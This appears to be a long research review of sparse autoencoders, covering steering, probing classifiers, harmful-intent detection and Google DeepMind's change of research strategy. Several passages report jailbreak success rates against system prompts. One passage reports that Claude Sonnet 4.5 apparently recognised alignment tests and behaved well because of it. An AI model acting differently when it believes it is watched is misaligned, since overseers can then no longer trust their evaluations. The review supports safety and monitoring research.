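They counted a post as a match for a latent if the latent fired on more than a threshold fraction of the post's tokens. They then measured how well each latent's matches agreed with each tag using an adjusted F1 score, which is high when the latent matches most posts with the tag and few without it. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They developed the method on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven forums, then tested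 it on another layer and four more forums.

To steer the model, the researchers clamped each latent at 20 strengths, generated 20 responses at each, and chose the best strength for that latent by cross-validation. On several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's score for LoRA. The researchers acknowledge that it was still below the score for prompting, so the "simple baselines" in the title do not include prompting, which is the simplest.

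Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they chose the steering strength separately for every concept, and used a single constant strength only when tuning the training settings of their methods. Jørgensen and Hansen may have confused the two, since they say AxBench used one value throughout and describe choosing a strength for each latent as a change from it. They tried more strengths than AxBench did and used more responses to choose between them, but this cannot explain most of the improvement, because their results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores when they tested 100 random latents with the old Neuronpedia labels.

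The latents that the method selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels instead of getting new ones. Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly, so in this experiment a close match between a latent's activity and a human tag was already a useful basis for choosing latents. That seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples did not help.

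However, the two studies selected latents differently. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to find a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with more than 130,000 latents and many possible tags, and kept only the pairs that fitted best. Their results show that some latents can steer a model well towards a recognisable subject, but not how often an SAE will have a good latent for a subject chosen in advance.

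The comparison with LoRA is not like for like either, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on the new concepts. They did test prompting on those concepts, and its score rose too, which they thought might be because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might also have improved, since "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description of a token pattern.

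A fair test would use the same tags, layers, instructions and judge for every method. It should include difference-in-means, because a method that uses tagged posts to select a latent loses the advantage of working without labels, and difference-in-means could compute a steering direction directly from the same posts.

One result is less affected by these problems. With the new labels, SAEs closed most of the gap with prompting on the concept rating alone, which ignores fluency and relevance. The selected latents therefore bring their concepts into the text. The remaining difference in the overall score must come mostly from less fluent or less relevant responses, a drawback that O'Brien and colleagues had also found.

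### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair competitor because developers train chat models to follow instructions. AxBench's task suits prompting especially well because every concept has a written description and the goal is to include the concept in an answer. The prompts were also stronger than a casual user's, since another language model wrote them and could add examples.

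The comparison is still fair for someone who just wants a particular output. The training has already happened, and a prompt takes little effort and needs no access to the model's activations. SAEs would not have ranked first in AxBench even without prompting, because fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means also did better than SAEs.

The objection is stronger where instructions are unreliable. In O'Brien and colleagues' multi-turn attacks, malware requests succeeded 8 percent of the time against the system prompt and 40 percent when the latent was clamped at 12. Requests about Molotov cocktails succeeded 97 percent of the time against the prompt and 45 percent against the clamp. The prompt did slightly better on average, but a developer who cared most about the Molotov attack would prefer the clamp if the loss of general ability were acceptable. Wu and colleagues also mention a success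 from 2024, in which Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in its code.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful as a research tool than in production. For example, a latent that fires on posts about baseball might only be responding to a quirk of those posts. The label "baseball" has much better support if turning the latent up makes the model write about baseball in answer to unrelated instructions. Prompting the model to write about baseball cannot provide that evidence, because it does not test what the latent does.

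## Do SAE features make better classifiers than linear probes?

In AxBench's detection test, even the SAE latents that Wu and colleagues chose with labelled examples scored slightly below a linear probe. But the probe had plenty of correctly labelled examples of each concept, whereas someone trying to detect a rare behaviour may have only a few, some of them mislabelled. SAEs seemed more likely to help in that situation.

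The argument for SAE features is that they should reduce overfitting. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has about 3,500 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 30 examples has over 100 weights per example. Many directions will separate those examples perfectly, but most of them will do worse on new text. A classifier limited to 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit coincidences in the data, provided the latents represent real concepts. For the same reason, it might do better when one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test text is of a different kind from the training text.

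However, an SAE discards part of the activation, so a linear probe should do better when good data are plentiful. Picking the 16 latents from many thousands using the same few examples also adds another chance to overfit.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic on separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one called "human".

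A classifier needs one list of numbers per prompt, but the model computes a separate activation for every token. The researchers either used the last token alone or took each latent's highest value across the prompt (max-pooling). Max-pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents.

With max-pooling, SAE latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic datasets, or slightly better. On the "human" dataset, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues thought max-pooling might have overfitted the latents to the synthetic prompts. Such overfitting would matter because a deployed classifier has to work on prompts from real users.

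The SAE classifier's clearest advantage was on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64. Its AUROC on these was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

Reading the latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that counted as evidence of harmlessness fired on instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless prompts. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated nearly all of them harmless. Phrases found by examining the raw-activation classifier, such as "thanks in advance", were much less effective.

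A classifier trained only on the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE missed, did about as well as one trained on the latents, so the latents did not capture all the useful information. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the sparsity penalty had shrunk the latents' activations and left traces of each feature in the error. They called raw activations a strong baseline and thought these might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

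### "Absolutely something!"

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels then tried the idea on over 60 datasets in a two-week research sprint under Neel Nanda. They titled the resulting post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!"

They used Gemma 2 9B and reported that SAE probes had an advantage in two situations. When they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27 percent of all cases and in 35 percent of cases with fewer than 34 examples. When they mislabeled 30 percent of the training examples, SAE probes beat the best baseline on more than 40 percent of datasets, and with more mislabeling, they did so on more than 60 percent. They found no advantage with unbalanced classes or changed test data.

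With few training examples, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses. A method that wins a third of the time helps only if the user can tell in advance when to choose it, so the result for scarce data is weaker than it looks. Subhash and Josh nevertheless concluded that SAE probes were "a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit".

### A test of the whole toolkit

The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested that conclusion on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including whether a headline came from the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a tweet expresses happiness. The texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

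For each task, they ran the texts through the model and encoded the last token's activation with the SAE. They then scored every latent i by how much its average activation differed between the two classes:

scoreᵢ = |average of zᵢ on positive examples − average of zᵢ on negative examples|

They kept the 16 or 128 highest-scoring latents and trained a logistic regression on them, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

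The five baselines used the raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on the main directions of variation (PCA), a nearest-neighbour method, an ensemble of decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings for each.

They called their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". They chose the baseline that did best on validation data (examples held back from training) and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the process. If an SAE probe scored 0.92 on validation and 0.86 on test, while the best baseline scored 0.90 and 0.89, the user would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.03. The comparison therefore measures what someone gains by having SAE probes available when they don't know in advance where the probes work.

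| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | SAE chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No average improvement |
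| Changed test data | Language, names or style, on 8 tasks | SAE often worse |

In the last two conditions, the validation data would be misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The Llama experiments covered every condition except changed test data and gave the same overall result, though SAEs did unusually well on a few tasks.

When the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, the SAE probes had lower average scores in all conditions, even though the researchers chose which SAEs to include using test scores, which gave SAEs a slight advantage. This comparison matters because the quiver test may penalise SAEs unfairly. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. Adding several SAE probes also created more chances to pick one that had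 done well by luck.

Probes worked better with SAEs that had more active latents, and on almost every task the score rose when the probe could use more latents. Both results also count against the original argument that a few meaningful latents would be enough. Dictionary size made little difference. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the trend was not statistically significant.

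### Why the probes failed in French

One of the altered tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On test texts translated into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The researchers also tested whether SAE probes failed on altered data because they included irrelevant latents. They gave OpenAI's o1 model descriptions of eight latents for each of three tasks and asked it to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses on altered data, so most of the failure came from the relevant latents themselves.

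This seems to contradict Anthropic's success with Korean and Hebrew. The SAEs' training data may explain part of the difference. According to Subhash and Josh, the Gemma SAEs were trained mainly on English text, while Anthropic added biology text to suit its task. The tasks also differ. A latent for a particular English phrase is less likely to work across languages than one for dangerous pathogens.

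### Pooling with attention

The researchers still had to explain why Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs. Anthropic's single task may have suited SAEs by chance, or its baseline may have been weak.

Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the latents and the raw activations. Max-pooling makes sense for latents because a high value anywhere in the prompt suggests that the latent's concept appeared. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly for raw activations, where it makes much less sense because each dimension mixes many concepts under superposition.

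They built a better baseline, an attention probe, which learns which tokens to use. It has two learned directions, q and v. If xₜ is the activation at token t, then

aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v)

The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest for tokens whose activations point along q. The vector v measures the concept. If only one sentence of a long prompt is harmful, the probe can learn to give that sentence most of the weight. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might help both latents and raw activations.

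On a sample of the tasks, last-token SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2 percent of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, but the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines included attention probes and both sides could choose between last-token and pooled methods.

These percentages rest on few tasks. The paper describes a sample of 60, but its table of results lists 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. On 21 of the 46, the last-token linear probe already scored at least 0.99, so there was almost no room for another method to do better. The differences are easier to see on harder tasks:

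| Task | Linear probe, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Text is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweet expresses sadness | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Medical text is about digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

An SAE probe beats the last-token linear probe on all five, but the attention probe beats every SAE probe on three. The table also favors SAEs because it reports the best of six SAE probes, selected on the test data. So most of the SAE probes' apparent advantage came from reading the whole text, which does not require an SAE.

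### Finding bad labels

The team's favourite early result came from CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on ungrammatical text, and where its activations conflicted with the labels, the labels often seemed to be wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical.

To check, Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority answer as correct. By this standard, 25 percent of the labels were wrong. They acknowledged that the models' judgements depended on the wording of the prompt, and an earlier check by people with linguistic training had found 13 percent disagreement, so 25 percent may be too high.

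They later found that ordinary logistic regression could pick out mislabelled sentences too, so finding the errors didn't require an SAE. The sentences where its predictions most confidently contradicted the labels included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn".

The SAE kept some advantage, though, because the single latent was less influenced by the bad labels. On the mislabelled sentences alone, it agreed with the language models considerably more often than logistic regression did. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

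A similar case involved a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent with an AUROC of 0.82 fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation, and the researchers found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They then ran the baseline logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The same flaw could have been found using the baseline alone, but nobody had examined it that way before seeing the SAE latent fire on punctuation.

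### The corrected post

The first post has a new title and a correction at the top, both added after the full study was finished. The correction says that the results are "now substantially more negative" and that SAE probes are not a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, the opposite of the original conclusion. It quotes the old title, and the original text remains below it.

In a follow-up post, Subhash and Josh wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that SAEs repeatedly gave promising results until the researchers worked hard on a baseline. They still saw some promise in using SAEs to examine datasets, because existing tools such as Neuronpedia made this much easier. They also thought their baseline method might miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data.

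Kantamneni and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Later papers, including *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), have used their set of tasks to benchmark other methods.

### Company reports in favour of SAEs

Two companies reported better results for SAEs in 2025. At OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, compared SAE probes with raw-activation probes on a version of GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment and violence, telling correct from incorrect answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews. For the SAE probes, they max-pooled the latents of a large SAE and usually kept about 1,000 of them. In a summary of the work, they claim that the SAE probes did better on most of the tasks.

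The raw-activation probes used the last token, or a maximum or average over the tokens, so the comparison has the same weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues found in Anthropic's. For developers who can spare extra computation, Tillman and Mossing preferred "prompted probing", which involves asking the model whether a passage contains, say, violence, and training a linear probe on the resulting activations. They found that this method needed fewer examples and generalised well.

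The other report, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), describes a system that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, the developers could train it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Goodfire claims that SAE probes kept their accuracy much better on real messages than raw-activation probes did, and that they also beat attention probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known business use of SAEs for such a purpose.

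This is the strongest claim for SAE classifiers, because it involves real data and includes attention probes, but it is Goodfire's account of its own product. Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from the academic ones, including a larger change between training and test data, a smaller dictionary and the use of Japanese. On English alone, SAE probes had no advantage over raw-activation probes. Goodfire's SAE was trained on Japanese as well as English text, whereas the SAEs that failed in French were trained mostly on English. Its system also classified each token rather than a whole prompt, which reduced the need for the pooling that makes attention probes useful.

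Even there, a smaller language model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes and more partial ones. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend, because a developer can add one for a new kind of data without retraining anything else. It also says they cost 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to do the job. Both advantages also apply to ordinary probes.

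*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, select latents and build baselines.

### Evidence from 2026 and from deception probes

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing might be a poor test of SAEs, since even a model's true features might give a classifier only a small advantage. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* provides some support for this. On eight text-classification tasks, SAE latents never beat raw activations. A slower, more thorough method of finding the sparse code did better than the SAE but beat raw activations by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

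The SAEs themselves are also part of the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with some features that tend to occur together and others that are special cases of broader ones. They tested each latent as a detector for the true feature it matched best. No SAE design was perfect, and the SAEs were again poor classifiers, even though every feature was a direction that an SAE could have learned.

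The original argument seemed most promising for tasks like detecting deception, where examples are rare and future cases may look different. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Tillman and Mossing say these probes perform strongly, often better than methods that see only the model's outputs. Goodfire cites the Apollo work, along with Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well than probes on raw activations.

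There may also be simpler ways to cope with scarce examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained linear, attention and SAE probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example. With ten or fewer positive examples, using all the available negative examples instead of an equal number raised the five best probes' AUROC by about 0.05 on average. The gain did not clearly carry over to a different kind of spam, but the method requires only more examples of normal behaviour, which are usually easy to collect.

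## What did Google DeepMind test, and what did it decide?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, then tested them on a task where it expected them to do well. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published the results and a decision about the team's research.

### Why the team wanted a practical test

Smith and colleagues distinguished two reasons for building SAEs. The first is to find the concepts a model actually uses. They thought current SAEs were clearly far from this and were unsure whether such "true concepts" exist. The second is to understand a model well enough to do something useful, such as discovering whether it is only pretending to share its developers' goals. An approximate description might be enough for that, but researchers would need a way to tell whether SAEs were bringing them closer to that goal.

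The team reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with such hard problems, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a task that had an objective measure of success, mattered to people outside the field, and might give SAEs an edge. Even if the SAE did not beat a strong baseline, coming close while working in a different way would have been a reason to keep refining the method.

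This reasoning is open to doubt, because some uses may need a nearly complete dictionary. For example, a list missing half of a model's features does little to show that the model has no deceptive ones. But Sam Marks, who led the work on *Sparse Feature Circuits* and disagreed with other parts of the post, made a similar argument in a comment. He wrote that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

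### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose to detect whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. The label depends on the user's intent, not the model's response, so a harmful prompt is still labeled harmful if a jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training) causes the model to comply.

The main question was how well the probes would work on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few latents, for concepts such as danger or violence, to work better on such prompts than a linear probe.

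| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench, a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful prompts | Four | Two different ones |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | Two | Two different ones |
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

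The jailbreaks made harmful prompts look less harmful, while the harmless tasks looked more harmful than they were. One such task was to count the words in a quoted dangerous request. A probe that only detected alarming words would therefore fail on both. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data to make the final test harder.

The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking each value's maximum over the whole prompt (max-pooling) worked best, but reading only the marker that closes the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker, which would explain why max-pooling helped less here than in Anthropic's bioweapons experiments.

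The first SAE results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether its SAEs were the cause. It had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models on ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies. So it trained new SAEs on real chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on the same data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount. Neither resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning nor adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE data made a significant difference. The main comparison included both the fine-tuned SAEs and the originals.

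### What the probes found

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. A single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. SAE probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap. With about 20, they fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution test, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

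The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so any drop in performance compared with probes on the original activations had to come from what the SAE changed or left out. The table shows the size of the drop.

| SAE | Training | Test, same kind of data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
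| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the measure the team used for the linear probe, the original SAE raised the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. On familiar data, the same SAE seemed to preserve nearly everything the probe needed, so researchers who had tested only on that data would have missed most of the loss. The result also means that limiting the probes to a few latents cannot fully explain why they did worse.

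The linear probe scored nearly perfectly, however, so SAEs had almost no room to do better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about harder tasks on which linear probes make many mistakes. It does show that, for this safety task, a well-known method that takes little compute already worked extremely well. Smith and colleagues were surprised by this and suggested that companies could use linear probes to monitor their most advanced models inexpensively.

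### How much one experiment can prove

The SAEs helped the team clean the data used to train the linear probe. When the team looked for latents that separated the harmful and harmless training prompts, one of the best seemed to fire on question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and then done worse on unfamiliar data. The scores therefore understate how useful the SAEs were, although Kantamneni and colleagues had used ordinary probes to find similar flaws in other datasets.

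It is also unclear why the SAE probes generalised badly. They did well on new examples from the familiar sources, so they had not simply memorised the training set. They must have relied more than the linear probe did on patterns that held in those sources but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues considered several explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a short list of latents for it.
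- The SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form, or missed some of them.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so that choosing only a few latents does not favour the meaningful ones.

They guessed that the answer was a mixture. Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts, but it wouldn't help if harmful intent has no short description. The lack of one could be a fundamental problem for SAEs, because harmful intent is the kind of concept people want them to find. It could also just mean that "harmful" depends on the judgement of whoever labels the data, but then it is surprising that the linear probe worked so well on prompts from other sources.

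A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' post suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the datasets. A probe trained on the labels would learn the datasets' concept, while an SAE might correctly find the model's. The reader proposed testing instead whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. This would be a better test of whether latents describe the model, but it would not help a company that wants to detect content that is harmful under its own policy.

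Marks objected more generally that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe using a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not specific to SAEs. He would have preferred a test in which people read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. In the harmful-intent test, people used the latents to clean the data, but an algorithm chose the latents for the probes.

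Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied to Marks that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, and that team members disagreed about how much weight to give it. He would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than linear probes. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, whether because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model.

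Marks also thought that when an obvious method such as a linear probe beats SAEs, people should become less optimistic about interpretability in general. He did not consider using a probe only as a classifier to be interpretability. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, mostly agreed. He had become less optimistic about the whole field since the first experiments and had largely moved to other work.

### The wording of the decision

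Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited the negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, known flaws of SAEs, and a shortage of convincing successes. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines.

These results are not fully independent. Conmy also worked on the unlearning test, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored the probing study, so only the steering benchmark came from a separate group. But these researchers are unlikely to share a bias against SAEs, since they had put a lot of work into the method.

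In the post's summary, the team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and that SAEs "will remain a tool in our toolkit". "Fundamental" here means work on understanding and improving SAEs, rather than using them to study models. The team did not expect SAEs or related methods to be a "gamechanger" any time soon, and thought they might never be. It also speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs.

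The decision concerned one team's priorities, although the post is often read as saying that Google DeepMind abandoned SAEs. The team wrote that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs". It said it might return to the research if it found an important and tractable question, or if others made significant progress on the main flaws. It still considered SAEs promising for investigating mysterious model behaviour.

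The team also advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. It suggested that they instead take a known flaw, work out its cause, and check whether a change fixed it. Its example of recent progress was Matryoshka SAEs, where a fairly small change in training had greatly reduced feature absorption. The team also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with less compute, since an imperfect tool is easier to justify if it takes less compute to produce.

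For its next projects, the team mentioned comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Around the start of December 2025, the team announced a broader change of strategy in two blog posts. In a talk the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had moved away from the ambition of reverse-engineering models almost completely. It now wanted to work on problems that matter for developing artificial general intelligence safely and on which researchers can measure progress with today's models.

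Each project under this approach needs a long-term goal, which Nanda calls a "North Star", and a "proxy task", an objective test that researchers can run now. For example, the goal might be to make future models believe that nobody is testing them, and the proxy task might be to do this with a current model. A proxy task is closer to a downstream task than to the proxy metrics for SAEs, despite the similar name. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that passes an objective test.

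Nanda's main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in alignment tests, apparently because it could detect that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector from the model's activations as it ran. The model then seemed less likely to treat its situation as a test, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Nanda emphasised the method's simplicity and said that attempts to understand models almost completely had been useless for this problem.

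This is a good example of a simple method solving an urgent problem, but it is only one case. A two-week check also tends to favour ideas that produce results quickly. Nanda partly allowed for this by saying that a project without results could try a different approach to the same problem.

The team still saw some value in SAEs after changing its strategy. Nanda said they were "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers had not expected. But he said SAEs perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

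### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after the talk, the same team released its largest collection of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as, to Google DeepMind's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The collection covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

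Every layer of each model has SAEs for three sets of activations. Every layer also has transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a step of the computation by predicting the output of a block of neurons from its input. Researchers can connect the latents of transcoders in successive layers to trace how a model arrives at an answer. The release also includes models that span several layers.

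The release strongly suggests that Google DeepMind had not abandoned SAEs, but it did not mean that the team had changed its mind. The team's own post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, repeats that fundamental research on such tools is no longer a priority and says the team hopes the community will find them useful. The company's release post is more enthusiastic and compares the collection to a microscope that shows researchers what models are "thinking about".

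The design draws on several lessons from March. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the SAEs for chat models on the models' own replies, using Matryoshka training, and adapting a method from the March post for removing latents that fire very often.

Such latents are a problem because they are often hard to interpret, and the usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent them. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on 20 percent of tokens adds 0.2 to it, the same as 20 latents that each fire on 1 percent. The method in the March post instead makes the penalty for a latent with frequency p roughly proportional to

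p(1 + p/p₀)

where p₀ is a chosen frequency. If p₀ is 10 percent, the frequent latent now counts as 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, while the 20 rare ones together count as only 0.22. Training therefore favours the rare ones.

The average automated interpretability score can hide this problem. An SAE could score high on average because it has thousands of readable latents that each fire on a particular pair of words, even if a few unreadable latents do most of the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires.

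In Gemma Scope 2, a strong version of the frequency penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10 percent of tokens. It is less clear whether this makes the SAEs more useful. Smith and colleagues had warned that the penalty might just split one unreadable latent into several, or remove latents that represent something real, and they had not tested it on steering or probing.

McDougall and colleagues did not settle the question either. They evaluated reconstruction, firing frequency, automated interpretability and the size of the graphs that researchers can build from transcoders. They did not repeat the harmful-intent test, so their results don't show whether the new SAEs would have done better. They acknowledge that researchers still do not agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality. In their list of open problems, they ask others to find downstream tasks for comparing SAEs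 with simple baselines, and say that the team is "less excited" about research into new SAE designs.

By 2026, outside researchers were using the collection, including Delisle and Tan, who used it in their study of unusually large activations. Google DeepMind still offers the tools on its *Gemma Scope* page for investigating hallucinations, biases and jailbreaks.

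## Why do the features fall short on tasks?

Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had learned the right concepts badly, which better training might fix, or whether a few latents cannot represent harmful intent. The results on unlearning and steering are ambiguous in the same way.

Artificial data can help separate these possibilities. When researchers build each activation from a few directions they have chosen, the assumptions behind SAEs are true by construction, so any failure must come from the SAE. Researchers can then test whether the same failure occurs in real models.

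### How a latent comes to miss its own examples

The best-understood failure is feature absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mammals stops firing on pigs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this can happen whenever one concept implies another.

Suppose 100 tokens begin with S, and 20 of them are the word "short". Let g be the direction for "begins with S" and s the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The other S-words then have the activation g, and "short" has g + s. Two latents can reconstruct all of these activations exactly in two ways:

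| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The general latent adds | g | g |
| The specific latent adds | s | g + s |
| Tokens on which the general latent fires | 100 | 80 |
| Tokens on which the specific latent fires | 20 | 20 |
| Total firings | 120 | 100 |
| S-words that the general latent finds | 100% | 80% |

Absorption gives an equally good reconstruction with fewer firings, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours it. So does the older L1 penalty, which is on the sum of the latents' activations. If decoder directions have length 1, that sum falls from 120 to about 108, even though the specific latent needs an activation of √2 to add g + s. The encoder can easily produce this pattern if the general latent's encoder weights are g − s, because their dot product with the model's activation is 1 for an ordinary S-word and 0 for "short".

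Chanin and colleagues used the same proportions in a toy experiment. They placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one feature occur only alongside another that was five times as common. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. With only four features in 50 dimensions, there was no superposition, so the training objective caused the absorption.

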